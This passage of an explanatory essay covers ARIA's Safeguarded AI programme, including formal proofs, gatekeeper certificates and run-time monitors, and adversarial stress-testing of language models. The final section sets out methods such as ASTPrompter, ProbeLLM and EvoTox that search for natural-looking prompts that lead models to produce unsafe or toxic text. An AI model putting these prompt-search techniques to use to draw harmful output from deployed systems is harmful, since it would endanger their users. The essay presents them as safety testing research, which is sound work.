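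The change shows that two of the plan's assumptions were wrong or at least doubtful: that the programme needed its own specialised AI, and that governments and companies would agree on gatekeepers in time. It doesn't show that a gatekeeper can't work, because ARIA stopped the strand before its main phase began. ARIA says it chose software because results come faster there and because AI is making cyberattacks easier. But software is also where the critics' objections are weakest. Hatfield-Dodds, for instance, broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, although he doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe.

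Controlling physical systems under guarantees, the original ambition, is now a later goal. Ammann's thesis describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combination. ARIA also funds work on the mathematics such a certificate would need. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a team at the University of Birmingham that studies supermartingale certificates, which extend the certificates described earlier to random disturbances. In a simple version, a function $V$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value, $V(x_0)$. If the starting value is 0.01, for example, that probability is at most 1%. The bound covers all future time and is the kind of number that regulators ask for, but it still depends on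 having the right probabilities for the disturbances.

### Proofs written by AI

ARIA's cybersecurity work will test whether AI can greatly reduce the expert labour needed for formal proofs. Until recently, proofs about software required years of such labour. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, whose proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

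Language models have started to do some of this work. In a benchmark from 2025, off-the-shelf models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs that they met them. The success rate depended on the programming language:

| Language | Specifications met |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, because a separate checker rejects any proof with a mistake in it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, this checker can be just a few hundred lines long. The same principle could help with control systems, where Ammann's thesis suggests that AI could search for Lyapunov functions and similar certificates while a small, trusted program checks them.

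The checker can't determine whether the specification is correct. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in such omissions, and Ammann's thesis proposes tools that show people surprising cases and hidden assumptions.

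These results therefore don't settle the dispute with Dickson. He had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before it was too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts draft both, much as they already help programmers, and to find counterexamples to the drafts. People would still have to approve the final versions, since an AI system that wrote the world model by itself could build its errors into the guarantee.

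ARIA has set aside £20 million for the cybersecurity work. It planned to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and to fund a separate team to attack what they build. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers spend one week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA included the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and the threat model may leave out a real method of attack. The plan therefore does not rely on proof alone, much as ACAS X needed flight tests as well as simulations.

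The proofs also cover only attacks through code and network connections. ARIA estimates that these account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, while the rest comes from methods such as phishing or tampering with suppliers. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so it is too early to say whether the approach works.

### Stress testing language models

The most direct transfer so far is in testing, where researchers can use a search method without first building a complete world model. *ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing to a language model, a use that the Stanford centre's widened agenda now includes. The model under test, called the defender, fails when it produces unsafe text. The adversary, another language model, adds text to the conversation, and the defender continues it. Training rewards the adversary when likely text leads to a failure. The adversary's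 text takes the place of the disturbances in an aircraft encounter.

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the log-likelihood is a sum of one term per token, just as it is a sum of one term per time step for an aircraft. *ASTPrompter* looks for prompts with low perplexity, which is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

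A ten-token prompt has a perplexity of 10 if each token has a probability of 0.1, and 10,000 if each has a probability of 0.0001, as in near-gibberish. When both prompts lead to unsafe text, the first is usually more useful to find, because it looks more like something a user might write and a filter that blocks improbable text would miss it. Perplexity also makes it easier to compare prompts of different lengths. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a far lower total probability than ten such tokens, but the same perplexity.

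*ASTPrompter* trains its adversary with techniques that developers normally use to align language models with people's preferences. These techniques typically compare pairs of outputs and make the preferred one more likely. Here, a preferred prompt would be one that is probable and leads to unsafe text.

"Likely" means something different for chatbots than for aircraft. The encounter model for ACAS X came from radar recordings of real flights, whereas the probabilities for chatbot prompts come from a language model. Text that the model rates as likely may be rare among real users, and a malicious user may deliberately write something unlikely. The results can therefore show which prompts deserve attention first, but not how often a chatbot will fail in use.

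*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, as Lee and colleagues did for ACAS X, but looks for recurring failures instead of the most likely one. Each node in its tree holds a question, its verified answer, the model's response and whether the model failed. The search favours questions that have led to other failures and areas it has explored little. It also chooses between two ways of generating new questions, called Macro and Micro, each with its own tree.

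In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) search for prompts that lead to toxic replies. Their tool, EvoTox, uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes the prompts and keeps the most promising ones. A toxicity score guides the search, as a robustness score does in falsification. The researchers compare four versions of EvoTox with random search, existing collections of toxic prompts and adversarial attacks. Human evaluators rate how natural the prompts are and how toxic the replies seem.

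That score is harder to define than the distance between two aircraft. If a program scores toxicity, the search may find harmless replies that the program misjudges and miss harmful replies that it scores low. *ProbeLLM* avoids much of this problem by using questions with verified answers, but many harmful replies have no correct answer to compare them with.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international conference, divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. It gives verification a limited place under development, alongside specification and design, as one layer of defence among several. Tests like *ASTPrompter* fit best under risk assessment, and run-time guards under monitoring and control.
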